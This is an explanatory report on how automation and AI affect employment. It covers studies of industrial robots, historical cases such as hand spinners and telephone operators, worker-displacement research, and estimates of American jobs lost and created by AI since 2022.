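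Exports may help explain the growth in German service jobs. That growth came from districts exposed to robots in the car industry, while robots in other industries removed factory jobs without a similar gain. Germany exports many of its cars, so cheaper production could bring in foreign orders, some of them at the expense of car workers in other countries. Germany would then replace a larger share of its lost jobs than the world as a whole.

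Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found robots reduced employment in French regions, so the contrast isn't simply between Europe and America. With so few countries to compare, researchers can't tell how much of Germany's result came from its labour laws and how much from its exports.

### Why regional losses don't add up to a national total

Regional studies compare employment in places with more robots and places with fewer, so they don't measure effects that are equal in both. Suppose a country has two regions, and robots directly remove six jobs in one of them.

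| Other effects | Region with robots | Region without robots | Gap | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Cheaper goods add 3 jobs in each region | −3 | +3 | −6 | 0 |
| Weaker spending removes 2 jobs in each region | −8 | −2 | −6 | −10 |

Comparing the regions shows a gap of six jobs in every row, although the country loses six jobs, none or ten, depending on the row. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) write in *Adjusting to Robots* that "mapping to aggregate effects needs a model". Including every region in the comparison doesn't solve this problem, because national prices and incomes affect them all.

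Acemoglu and Restrepo built such a model for the United States. In it, robots make goods cheaper for buyers in every zone, and the profits go to households across the country. These benefits reduce the estimated loss from about six jobs per robot to 3.3. At that rate, the robots added between 1993 and 2007 eliminated roughly 400,000 jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo urge more caution about the national estimate than about the local one, because it depends on assumptions about trade, costs and how people respond to lower wages.

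One of those assumptions is that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. If each robot directly removes about three jobs and the country ends up with 3.3 fewer, the jobs created elsewhere didn't even offset the further losses at shops and builders. This is a rough reading of the model, but it implies a national replacement ratio of about zero, far from one for one.

The total is still small for an economy as large as America's. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, private workplaces that closed or cut staff lost about 18 times as many jobs as robots removed over 14 years in this estimate. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures, Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

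Huang (2024), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, applied a similar method to AI and found that between 2010 and 2021, the share of people in work fell more in American zones that adopted more AI. The result has the same limit, since it compares zones with each other and doesn't measure how many jobs the country lost. The data also end before most people had used a chatbot.

### Following the gains to other industries

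Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across countries instead of regions. *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) reports their finding that robots raised productivity and wages but had no measurable effect on total hours worked. That suggests robots created about one hour of work for each hour they replaced. But the German results show that an overall effect near zero can hide large losses and gains, and Graetz and Michaels did find that low-skilled workers lost out.

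Autor and Salomons looked at technology more broadly, in 28 industries across 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. Their measure was total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. For each industry, they used the growth of that industry's productivity in other countries, so that they wouldn't mistake a local boom for better technology.

Steel illustrates the effects they measured. If steelmakers become more productive, they may need fewer workers, as happened in the United States after the 1950s. But cheaper steel lets customers such as car makers and builders sell more and hire more people. Suppliers of ore and coal could gain or lose, since steelmakers sell more but may change what they buy. People whose incomes have risen also spend more on unrelated goods and services.

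| Where employment changed | Effect of faster productivity growth |
|---|---|
| The industry that became more productive | −0.95 |
| Its customers' industries | +0.97 |
| Its suppliers' industries | +0.10 (could be zero) |
| Other industries, through higher national income | About +0.6% for each 1% rise in real output |

Each of the first two figures shows the effect of a typical difference in productivity growth, which is not the same size for one industry as for the average of all its suppliers. So although the figures nearly match, they don't show that jobs were replaced almost one for one. To compare gains with losses, Autor and Salomons combined the effects, weighting each industry by its size. They concluded that gains in customer industries and from higher spending more than offset the losses, which implies that more than one job was gained for each job lost. Labour's share of income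 did not recover in the same way, so workers received a smaller part of what the industries produced even as employment grew.

The effect through national income is the least certain part of this result. Output and employment rise together in any boom, whether the cause is better technology, a tax cut or a surge in lending. To estimate this effect, Autor and Salomons dropped the controls for booms and recessions that they used elsewhere, so they may have credited technology with jobs that came from other sources of demand.

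Autor and Salomons' measure also covers every kind of technical progress. A better battery or a new drug can raise productivity without taking over anybody's tasks. This may explain why their results look so much better for employment than Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Technology as a whole could have created more jobs than it removed even if industrial robots, a small part of it, removed more than they created. Autor and Salomons say their data can't separate automation from other progress or show whether recent technologies are worse for workers than older ones.

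*Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage, 2022) came closer to isolating automation by studying "routine-replacing" technology, meaning computers and machines that take over tasks with clear rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. In Europe between 1999 and 2010, this technology displaced many workers, but the extra demand for products created more jobs than the technology removed, which again implies a ratio above 1. An earlier version of the study (Gregory and colleagues, 2016) reached the same conclusion for 27 countries.

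The size of the gain depended on who benefited from higher productivity. In the insurance example, if the insurer's owners kept half the saving and spent none of it in the country, only 30 of the 60 jobs in other industries would appear, and the overall ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.55.

The European estimate, like Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate for the United States, depends on a model to connect the displaced tasks to new demand. The European model produces a net gain in jobs, while the American one produces a net loss. Both could be right, because they cover different technologies, places and years. Neither supports a general rule that automation replaces the jobs it destroys one for one.

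### What a count of 127 studies can show

*Technology and jobs*, by Kerstin Hötte, Melline Somers and Angelos Theodorakopoulos, reviews 127 studies that measured how technology affected employment in at least one developed country. The three economists selected the studies from 8,748 articles published between 1988 and April 2021 and sorted them by how each one measured technology.

| Measure of technology | Studies | The reviewers' reading of the results |
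|---|---|---|
| Computers and communications | 45 | Losses offset, but the new jobs differ from the old ones |
| Productivity growth | 18 | Net effect more often negative than positive |
| Industrial robots | 17 | Losses generally offset |
| Innovation | 17 | New products mostly add jobs, while results for new processes are mixed |
| Other measures, such as patents or the risk of automation | 38 | Losses offset |

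(Some studies used more than one measure, so the numbers add up to more than 127.)

Of the studies with findings on technology's net effect on employment, 29% found an increase, 18% found a decrease, and 18% were inconclusive. The remaining 35% found that the effect depended on factors such as the type of technology or worker. These results are evidence against the claim that technology always destroys jobs on balance, or always creates them.

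The reviewers go further and conclude that new jobs typically "more than offset" the losses. But they compared numbers of studies, not jobs. About 69 studies supported the claim that technology replaces workers. About 64 found that it created new work directly, and about 23 found signs that it raised real incomes. The last two groups together outnumber the first, although some studies belong to both.

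A count of this kind gives every study equal weight, regardless of how many jobs were gained or lost. If three studies each found a gain of 10,000 jobs and a fourth found a loss of 400,000, the count would be three to one in favour of technology, despite a net loss of 370,000 jobs. A careful national study also counts the same as a small study of one industry.

The standard for job creation was also low. A study could count as support if it showed that demand rose for just one group of workers, even if demand for everyone else fell. Evidence of rising productivity could be enough to support the effect of higher incomes, whether or not anyone had spent the extra income or hired a worker. The reviewers acknowledge that such evidence doesn't prove every step from higher productivity to new jobs.

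Errors in the individual studies also affect the count. Thirty-eight of them looked at individual firms or workers, and such studies can pick up the growth of a firm that buys robots but miss its rivals' losses. Most of the 17 robot studies drew on the same international database, so they aren't independent tests, and any errors in its figures for how many robots an industry uses would affect most of them.

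The reviewers wrote on the economics site VoxEU that none of the studies had assessed AI or other emerging technologies, and that it was unclear how far the findings applied to the future.

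## Whether the people who lose jobs get the new ones

Even when automation creates as many jobs as it destroys, the people who lost work may not get the new ones. To learn what happens to displaced workers, researchers have to follow them, or their towns and trades, for years.

### Hand spinners

Before spinning factories, women made yarn at home on spinning wheels. The economic historian Ben Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of Britain's population, did this work around 1770. Nearly all were women, and some were children. Spinning was probably the largest source of work outside farming. Women could fit it around other jobs, and it was sometimes their only paid work in the months when farms weren't hiring.

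Between 1760 and 1830, machines raised the output of each spinner more than a hundredfold. They took over cotton spinning first, then wool and flax. By the 1830s all spinning took place in factories.

Britain had no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider pieced together evidence from more than 200 written sources. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found work for women almost everywhere. In 1834, an official survey about poor relief received answers from 1,563 parishes, of which 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Among the places that appear in both sets of records, only one had been short of work for women around 1770, but half were by 1834, and none still reported any spinning.

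The new factories employed few of the people whose work they replaced. In 1851 less than 1% of Britain's population of about 21 million worked in the factory jobs that the machines had directly created, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. Women and girls therefore held at most about 100,000 of them, compared with the 700,000 or so jobs that had disappeared.

Some spinners found other work. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that cheap yarn created many jobs in weaving, which may help explain why a survey in 1797 found only a few places with too little work. But even in 1820, cotton handweaving employed only about a third as many people as hand spinning once had, and machines were about to take over weaving too.

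Schneider's evidence shows that many places lacked work for women in the 1830s, some sixty years after the machines arrived. It is less clear how much of the shortage the machines caused, because the end of the Napoleonic Wars had brought a long farming slump that also reduced women's work. However, several parishes named the loss of spinning without being prompted. Nobody knows exactly how many women stayed out of work or how their families made up the lost income.

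Mokyr and colleagues found no sign of large-scale technological unemployment in the Industrial Revolution. Schneider thinks economic historians overlooked the spinners because most were women who combined several kinds of work. When spinning disappeared, many still had some work at harvest time but none in winter, so they were not simply unemployed. He suggests losing this work helped push women out of paid employment, and notes that women's employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

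### Weavers and Engels' pause

Handloom weavers kept their work longer than the spinners did, but their pay fell by almost 60% before most of the trade disappeared. The new jobs their children could take in engineering or telegraphy were of little use to a fifty-year-old weaver.

Wages for British workers in general also barely rose between 1800 and 1840, after adjusting for prices, even though output per worker grew by more than a third. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s. Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, so profits rose first, and wages caught up only after owners had invested enough of those profits. Korinek and Suh's model of AI includes a similar race between automation and investment.

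Historians disagree about how long the pause lasted, partly because they measure the cost of living differently. Some estimates show wages rising strongly after 1820, but the one Mokyr and colleagues cite shows a total gain of less than 30% from the 1780s to the mid-1850s.

Neither figure shows what happened to displaced workers. An average wage combines the rising pay of factory workers with the falling pay of people who worked at home, and it leaves out former spinners who now earn nothing.

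### Bootmakers

English bootmaking came close to one-for-one replacement. The economic historian Hillary Vipond traced the trade through the censuses of 1851 to 1911, as machines took over much of the work. According to Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), which reprints her abstract, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, or about 0.95 new jobs for each one lost.

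The new jobs were often in different places from the old ones. Craft bootmakers had worked all over Britain, but the more specialised factory tasks clustered in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, which each gained more than 30,000 bootmakers, according to AFSEE's *A shoemaker's tale*. A boy in Devon who might once have learned the trade from a neighbour had to move or do something else.

Few existing bootmakers lost their work. The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. The population of England and Wales doubled over these sixty years, so more people needed boots. The trade might have added many more jobs without the machines.

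### Telephone operators

At a manual telephone exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With dial telephones, callers made the connection themselves by turning a dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange. The changeover took a few minutes, and the local newspaper usually announced the date, so researchers know exactly when the work disappeared.

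Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared American cities that switched to dial telephone service at different times, concentrating on those with up to 100,000 people. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939. Telephone companies automated mainly because manual exchanges became too costly as the network grew. A city's job market had little to do with the timing, which makes the comparison more trustworthy.

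In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, hired mostly from this group. After a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of operators in the group immediately fell by 50–80%.

National totals hide much of this loss. Telephone companies employed about 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a fall of 16%. But the number of young, white, American-born women among them fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators, most of them older women, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Exchanges still needed experienced staff for long-distance and emergency calls.

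Although the number of older operators grew nationally, many of those in the newly automated cities lost their jobs. To find out what became of them, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They used family trees that genealogists had posted online, which let them follow women whose surnames changed when they married. They compared the operators they traced with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

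Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later if their city had changed over. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the changeover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 percentage points.

A 1933 government report, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for a telephone company again, 33 had jobs in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

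### The young women who came later

Young women who reached working age after the changeover did better, and were as likely to have a job as their peers in cities that still had manual exchanges. The table shows how the occupations of those with jobs changed.

| Occupation | Change for every 100 operator jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Restaurant workers | +54 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +34 |
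| Beauty parlour workers | +8 |
| Sales clerks | +5 (could be zero) |
| Office machine operators | +3 |
| Other office clerks | −17 (could be zero) |

Women aged 21 to 25 moved mainly into secretarial work, which paid about as well as switchboard work. Those aged 16 to 20 more often took waitressing jobs, which paid less.

The best estimate is that other jobs replaced the lost operator jobs about one for one in this group, but the margin of error is wide. The lost operator jobs equaled 0.66% of all young women in the group, and total employment could have changed by about −0.8 to +0.9 percentage points. At the lower end of that range, other jobs would have replaced none of the loss. Wages showed no clear fall, but a drop of as much as 10% is within the margin of error.

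The new jobs did not come from cheaper telephone calls, since telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced dialling. Dialling also saved little time, less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, it was close to "so-so" automation, which should have been bad for employment.

Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for workers who were suddenly easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. This is some of the best direct evidence for the balancing force that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, although growth in restaurant jobs didn't follow this pattern.

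The young women found other work only where other employers were hiring women like them. In cities where the Great Depression began most severely, employment among young women fell after the changeover. Displacement also hurt them more in factory towns, where most employers wanted men.

### Swedish workers in shrinking occupations

Automation usually removes jobs more slowly than the dial telephone did. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied this slower loss in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* by following about 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They counted an occupation as declining if its American equivalent had lost at least a quarter of its jobs by 2016. These occupations also shrank in Sweden, ending up roughly 20–30% smaller than if they had grown like the others.

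Over the next 28 years, workers who started in a declining occupation earned 2–5% less than similar workers in other occupations, a total loss of one to two years of their starting pay. They also worked two to six fewer months. The results were similar when Edin and colleagues looked only at declines linked to technology.

Most of these workers therefore found other jobs or kept their old ones. The comparison may even exaggerate their losses, because technology probably raised the incomes of the people they were compared with, which would widen the gap without making these workers poorer.

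The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation had larger losses than average, losing 8–11% of their earnings and more than a year of work. One explanation is that workers who struggled in their old occupation also found it harder to get hired in a new one. Losses were also larger during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s.

Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time, and retraining for just under a tenth. Among people aged 37 to 48 in 1985, about half of the lost time came from slightly earlier retirement.

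Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on helping people change jobs, so its workers may have fared better than workers elsewhere would have. But Edin and colleagues, using less precise data, found similarly modest average losses in the United States.

### Dutch workers at firms that automated

An occupation can shrink because thousands of firms each stop hiring, so Swedish averages don't show what happens inside a firm when it automates. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, studied this in the Netherlands, where firms report how much they pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service.

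Most firms spend little on automation in a normal year and occasionally make a large investment. In a 2020 draft, Bessen, Goos and colleagues counted a firm as automating when this spending reached at least three times its usual share of costs. Of the 35,567 firms in the data, 10,422 met this threshold at least once between 2000 and 2016. The researchers tracked people who had worked at these firms for at least three years.

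After a firm automated, its existing workers became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost an average of 9% of one year's earnings, or slightly more than a month's pay. The loss came from working fewer days, and the 2020 draft found no sign that people earned less per day worked. Benefits made up only part of the lost pay, and older workers became more likely to retire early.

The average includes everyone who stayed at the firm and lost nothing. If one worker in ten bore the whole loss, each would have lost 90% of a year's pay. Older workers, people with a middle level of education and employees of small firms lost the most.

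Firms' investments in computers caused no such losses, which matches the contrast that Acemoglu and Restrepo found between robots and computers in American regions.

### Who bears the loss

Telephone operators fit a common pattern in which automation hurts older workers more than newcomers, who can adjust. A school-leaver can choose another trade before spending years learning the old one. Someone of fifty has more skills that the machine makes worthless and less time to learn new ones. The Dutch results fit this pattern too.

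In English bootmaking and among German factory workers whose firms installed robots, however, existing workers mostly kept their jobs, while employers hired fewer young people. Whether the old or the young lose out depends partly on whether employers dismiss staff or stop hiring. Labour laws and the design of the machine both influence that choice. A telephone exchange, for example, could not lay off its operators gradually, because callers needed a fully staffed switchboard until the day the dials started working.

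Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, used patents to separate technology that saves labour from technology that makes workers more productive. Using American earnings records from 1978 to 2016, they found that labour-saving technology reduced existing workers' earnings by similar amounts at all ages. More than half of the loss came from a higher risk of losing a job and earning much less in the next one.

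Technology that made workers more productive raised employment in the occupations it affected. Newcomers to those occupations earned more, but existing workers earned slightly less on average. The oldest and best-paid workers, whose experience was with the older tools, lost the most. Even augmentation, which creates new work, can therefore leave some people worse off in their own occupation.

### Retirement and reduced hiring

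If an occupation shrinks slowly enough, nobody has to be dismissed. Suppose people work for 40 years and never change occupation, and an employer's staff are spread evenly over those 40 years. One-fortieth of the original staff retires each year, so an employer who hires no replacements will halve the workforce in 20 years without layoffs. In practice, people also leave for other jobs, as about one in ten bank tellers does each year, so the workforce can shrink much faster.

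Edin and colleagues give this as a likely reason why the Swedish losses were smaller than those found in other studies of mass layoffs. Of all the workers they followed, including those in growing occupations, only 29% were still in their 1985 occupation by 2013. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the Dutch study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, likewise found that automation affected workers more gradually than mass layoffs and displaced far fewer of them.

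High turnover doesn't protect everyone. Up to 40% of AT&T's operators left each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose 78% of its operators in three years, close to the 80% cut that AT&T expected in large cities. Each changeover took two or three years to prepare, but the exchange needed a full staff until the changeover. Turnover was also lower among the older women who had made the job a career, and they lost the most.

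A slow decline gives existing workers time to retire, but it doesn't always protect their children, who still need jobs they can get. Hand spinning took decades to disappear, and most of the women who lacked work in 1834 were too young to have been spinning in 1770. The comparable generations in the American telephone towns found other jobs, but in many English parishes no other industry had grown up that would hire these women.

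When employers hire fewer people, part of the loss also falls on young people who would once have entered the occupation, as happened with bank tellers. The Swedish and Dutch studies follow people who already had jobs, so they don't measure this loss.

The speed of earlier changes depended on company organisation and market size as well as on how well the machines worked. Dial equipment existed in the 1890s, but AT&T did not convert its last exchanges until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business, so AT&T had to reorganise before it could automate. Even then, the changeover was profitable only in larger markets until the equipment improved.

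Edin and colleagues warn that rapid progress in machine learning could make occupations decline faster than the ones they studied, leaving less time for retirement and reduced hiring to absorb the loss. The earlier declines also largely spared the most skilled occupations. A lawyer or accountant who has spent years learning skills useful mainly in one profession could lose a larger share of their earnings than the average Swedish worker did.

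## Jobs lost and created by AI since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, banks, magazines and research groups have tried to count the American jobs that AI has removed and created. Their figures for gains and losses tend to measure different things, so they are hard to compare, although the gains usually look larger when both are published. Neither figure shows what employment would have been without AI. Most researchers who have looked for AI's effect on total employment have found little or no change so far. Some also find a shortage of jobs for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

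### Layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). American employers shed roughly 1.7 million workers in a typical month, according to an article in The Economist that Slashdot's *The Jobs Apocalypse Is Postponed. An AI Jobs Boom Is Here* (2026) quotes. Layoffs attributed to AI are therefore about 0.3% of the total.

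Goldman counts a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. This leaves out vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, which is how the shortfall arose at the Danish firms that adopted AI. The count may also include layoffs that had other causes. *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity's guide to the research, argues that many companies blamed AI for layoffs they made to correct for pandemic over-hiring or to impress investors. It doesn't estimate how many, so it can't be used to correct the 208,000 figure.

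The monthly figures support some of that suspicion. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI models did not get worse over those five months, so the count probably depends heavily on a few large announcements and on which explanation executives prefer at the time.

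Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without having AI do the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for the jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing them. A company that dismisses 100 people to pay for computer chips has cut 100 jobs because of AI without automating any of the work those people did.

Goldman separately estimated that, as of June 2026, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month, or 132,000 a year, in the industries it has changed most. Because the estimate comes from a model, it can include hiring that never happened, which a list of layoffs can't. But it already subtracts some job gains and may overlap with the layoffs, so it shouldn't be added to the 208,000.

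An effect of that size would be very hard to see in the national total. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Those revisions averaged 39,000 jobs a month, more than three times Goldman's estimate of AI's effect. Unemployment was low by past standards, at 4.1% in August, according to The Economist.

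### Data centres and AI jobs

Goldman's economists also estimate that the parts of construction exposed to data centres have gained 319,000 jobs since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction. Their June estimate was 212,000. The 319,000 is a gap between two growth paths, not a count of people building data centres. If data-centre contractors hire 100 electricians away from house-builders, the gap grows even though construction has no more jobs than before.

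Jean-Baptiste Say had this kind of job in mind when he wrote that machines take labour to build. The jobs come from spending on AI, and builders would have them for a while even if the finished data centres turned out to be useless. They end when the building is done. Suppose the 319,000 jobs last three years each and the 208,000 lost jobs would have lasted ten. The gains would then be 957,000 years of work and the losses 2.08 million. The gains are 1.5 times the losses in number of jobs, but less than half the losses in years of work.

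The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created around a million American jobs. Its total includes construction and power workers, staff at AI start-ups, new AI roles at established companies, and extra demand for workers whom AI makes more productive. It found that engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists had gained about 730,000 jobs above trend since 2022. If the million includes those jobs, they make up most of it. Some of them probably have little to do with AI.

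A count of jobs "above trend" also depends on the assumed trend. Suppose a group of occupations with 10 million workers grows by 3% a year for four years. It has gained about 430,000 extra jobs if it would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, but only about 217,000 if it would otherwise have grown by 2.5%.

The chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, also estimates that there are about a million "AI jobs", or 1% of professional jobs. This supports The Economist's estimate less than it seems to, because the two count different jobs. The Institute's figure covers existing professional jobs, including any that employers have merely renamed, while The Economist's includes builders and tries to count only additional jobs.

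A survey that asked workers directly produced much larger numbers for both jobs lost and jobs created. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling firm YouGov question 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had taken a job that did not exist before AI. Among roughly 160 million workers, those shares would mean nearly 5 million lost jobs and nearly 10 million new ones.

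Five million is more than twenty times Goldman's count of layoffs. Companies may not disclose AI's part in some layoffs. But workers can't always know why they lost a job either, and 3% of this sample is fewer than 40 people. If YouGov surveyed only employed people, it also missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

### Why the two columns give no replacement ratio

| Estimate | Losses | Gains | Gains divided by losses |
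|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 208,000 announced layoffs | 319,000 construction jobs above trend | 1.5 |
| Dixon's survey | 3% of workers lost a job | 6% took a new kind of job | 2 |
| The Economist | About 200,000 announced layoffs | About 1 million jobs, partly above trend | 5 |

None of these results is a replacement ratio. The Goldman and Economist figures use a much stricter test for losses than for gains. They count a job as lost to AI only if a company publicly blamed AI, but their gains include jobs that an estimator attributes to AI because employment grew faster than expected.

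Treating job losses and gains alike would change the result considerably. Since January 2023, employment has fallen by roughly 10% among customer-service workers and 15% among administrative assistants, according to The Economist. Customer service employs well over two million Americans, so a tenth of that workforce is at least as many jobs as companies have blamed on AI across all occupations. AI did not cause all of that decline, but it did not cause all of the growth in engineering either.

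Both columns also omit the indirect effects that accounted for most of the new jobs in the insurance example. Nobody has counted the restaurant jobs that exist because AI made some service cheaper, or the ones that closed because laid-off office workers stopped eating out. American investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, according to Lichtenberg, and some of that money might otherwise have paid people to build factories or flats.

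### Young workers in exposed occupations

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without AI by comparing workers whose jobs AI could affect with workers whose jobs it could not. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 of how far a language model could do each task.

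TechEquity objects to studies in which an AI model judges what AI can do. The objection is reasonable, but it matters less here because Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results from five other measures of exposure, some of which predate ChatGPT.

The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

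The study's headline figure of 19% comes from those two changes. If young people's jobs in exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, every 100 would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19% fewer than 110. On the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept widening. Workers over 30 had no comparable gap.

Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in jobs highly exposed to AI as in other jobs. Pay hardly differed between the groups, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

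The best evidence linking AI to the gap comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its model Claude and whether they hand over the task or get help doing it themselves. In occupations where people handed over one standard deviation more of the work, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and about the same for those over 40. Use that helped people do their own work had no such link with falling employment, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment.

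Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what new graduates know, because that knowledge comes from textbooks and written procedures, but worse at what people learn through years of practice. Their data fit this possible explanation, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

### How the total can grow while the gap widens

The table shows what happened to every 100 jobs that workers aged 22 to 25 held in November 2022.

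| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Three least exposed groups | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| All | 100 | 98 | −2% |

Growth in less exposed work made up for most of the loss, so young people's total employment barely fell. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, there would have been 12 more jobs per 100 young workers. But people of this age make up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2 jobs per 100 workers of all ages. Employment among the other workers easily hid a shortfall of that size.

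The gap in employment growth between exposed and less exposed occupations can also exaggerate job losses. If 10 graduates become electricians instead of accounts assistants, exposed employment falls by 10 and less exposed employment rises by 10. The gap is 20, though nobody is out of work. Regional studies of robots have the same problem. Such moves are probably not the main explanation for the gap here, because young people's employment in the less exposed occupations grew no faster than older people's did.

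The 19% therefore means that hiring for a particular kind of first job has fallen well behind hiring for others. It doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs in those occupations, and it isn't a national count of lost jobs.

### Other explanations for weak youth hiring

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing makes firms slower to hire. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, are among the critics who have raised this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested it using estimates of how strongly each occupation had responded to earlier changes in interest rates. Accounting for those responses reduced the gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The estimates mainly capture goods-producing industries, so they could miss some of the effect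 on offices. But the gap kept growing after interest rates came down.

A slump in technology hiring doesn't explain it either, since the gap remains without technology firms or computer occupations.

The timing gives more reason to doubt that AI caused these job losses. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations was already rising before ChatGPT's launch. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, says that other researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in both the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, though ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

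The pandemic accounts for part of this. Office work held up better than other work in 2020, and in the ADP data young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, and by November 2022 the two groups were back roughly where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points came after ChatGPT's release and took relative employment below its old level, which a return to normal alone would not explain.

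Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates, whose studies the pandemic disrupted and whose job market may have weakened for reasons other than AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved from 18 points to 9 and was only borderline statistically significant. In another version of the sample, it fell to 6 points and could have been due to chance.

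If graduates suffered from something unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But if AI does what graduates learn to do at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure, and the larger figure is better. The gap also appears in occupations where few people have degrees, which suggests that education alone doesn't explain it.

Employers may also avoid hiring beginners for jobs done from home because new staff are harder to train remotely. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the apparent link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work and still found a gap of 15 points. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles, while Brynjolfsson's team used payroll records, and nobody has yet settled which result is right.

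Since 2022, American firms have hired and dismissed fewer people overall. This slowdown hurts anyone looking for a first job, and graduates most of all, because they start work later. But it should not have produced a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 or in jobs that need no degree, as it seems to have done.

Another explanation does involve AI, though not automation. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out that firms may change their hiring plans before they use any AI. A firm that leaves ten trainee posts empty because it expects software to do the work next year may have to fill them after all if the software can't do it.

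### How far the result applies to the whole country

ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and too few shops and restaurants, to be typical of the American economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with a large Census Bureau survey, which had data up to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, which was within the survey's margin of error.

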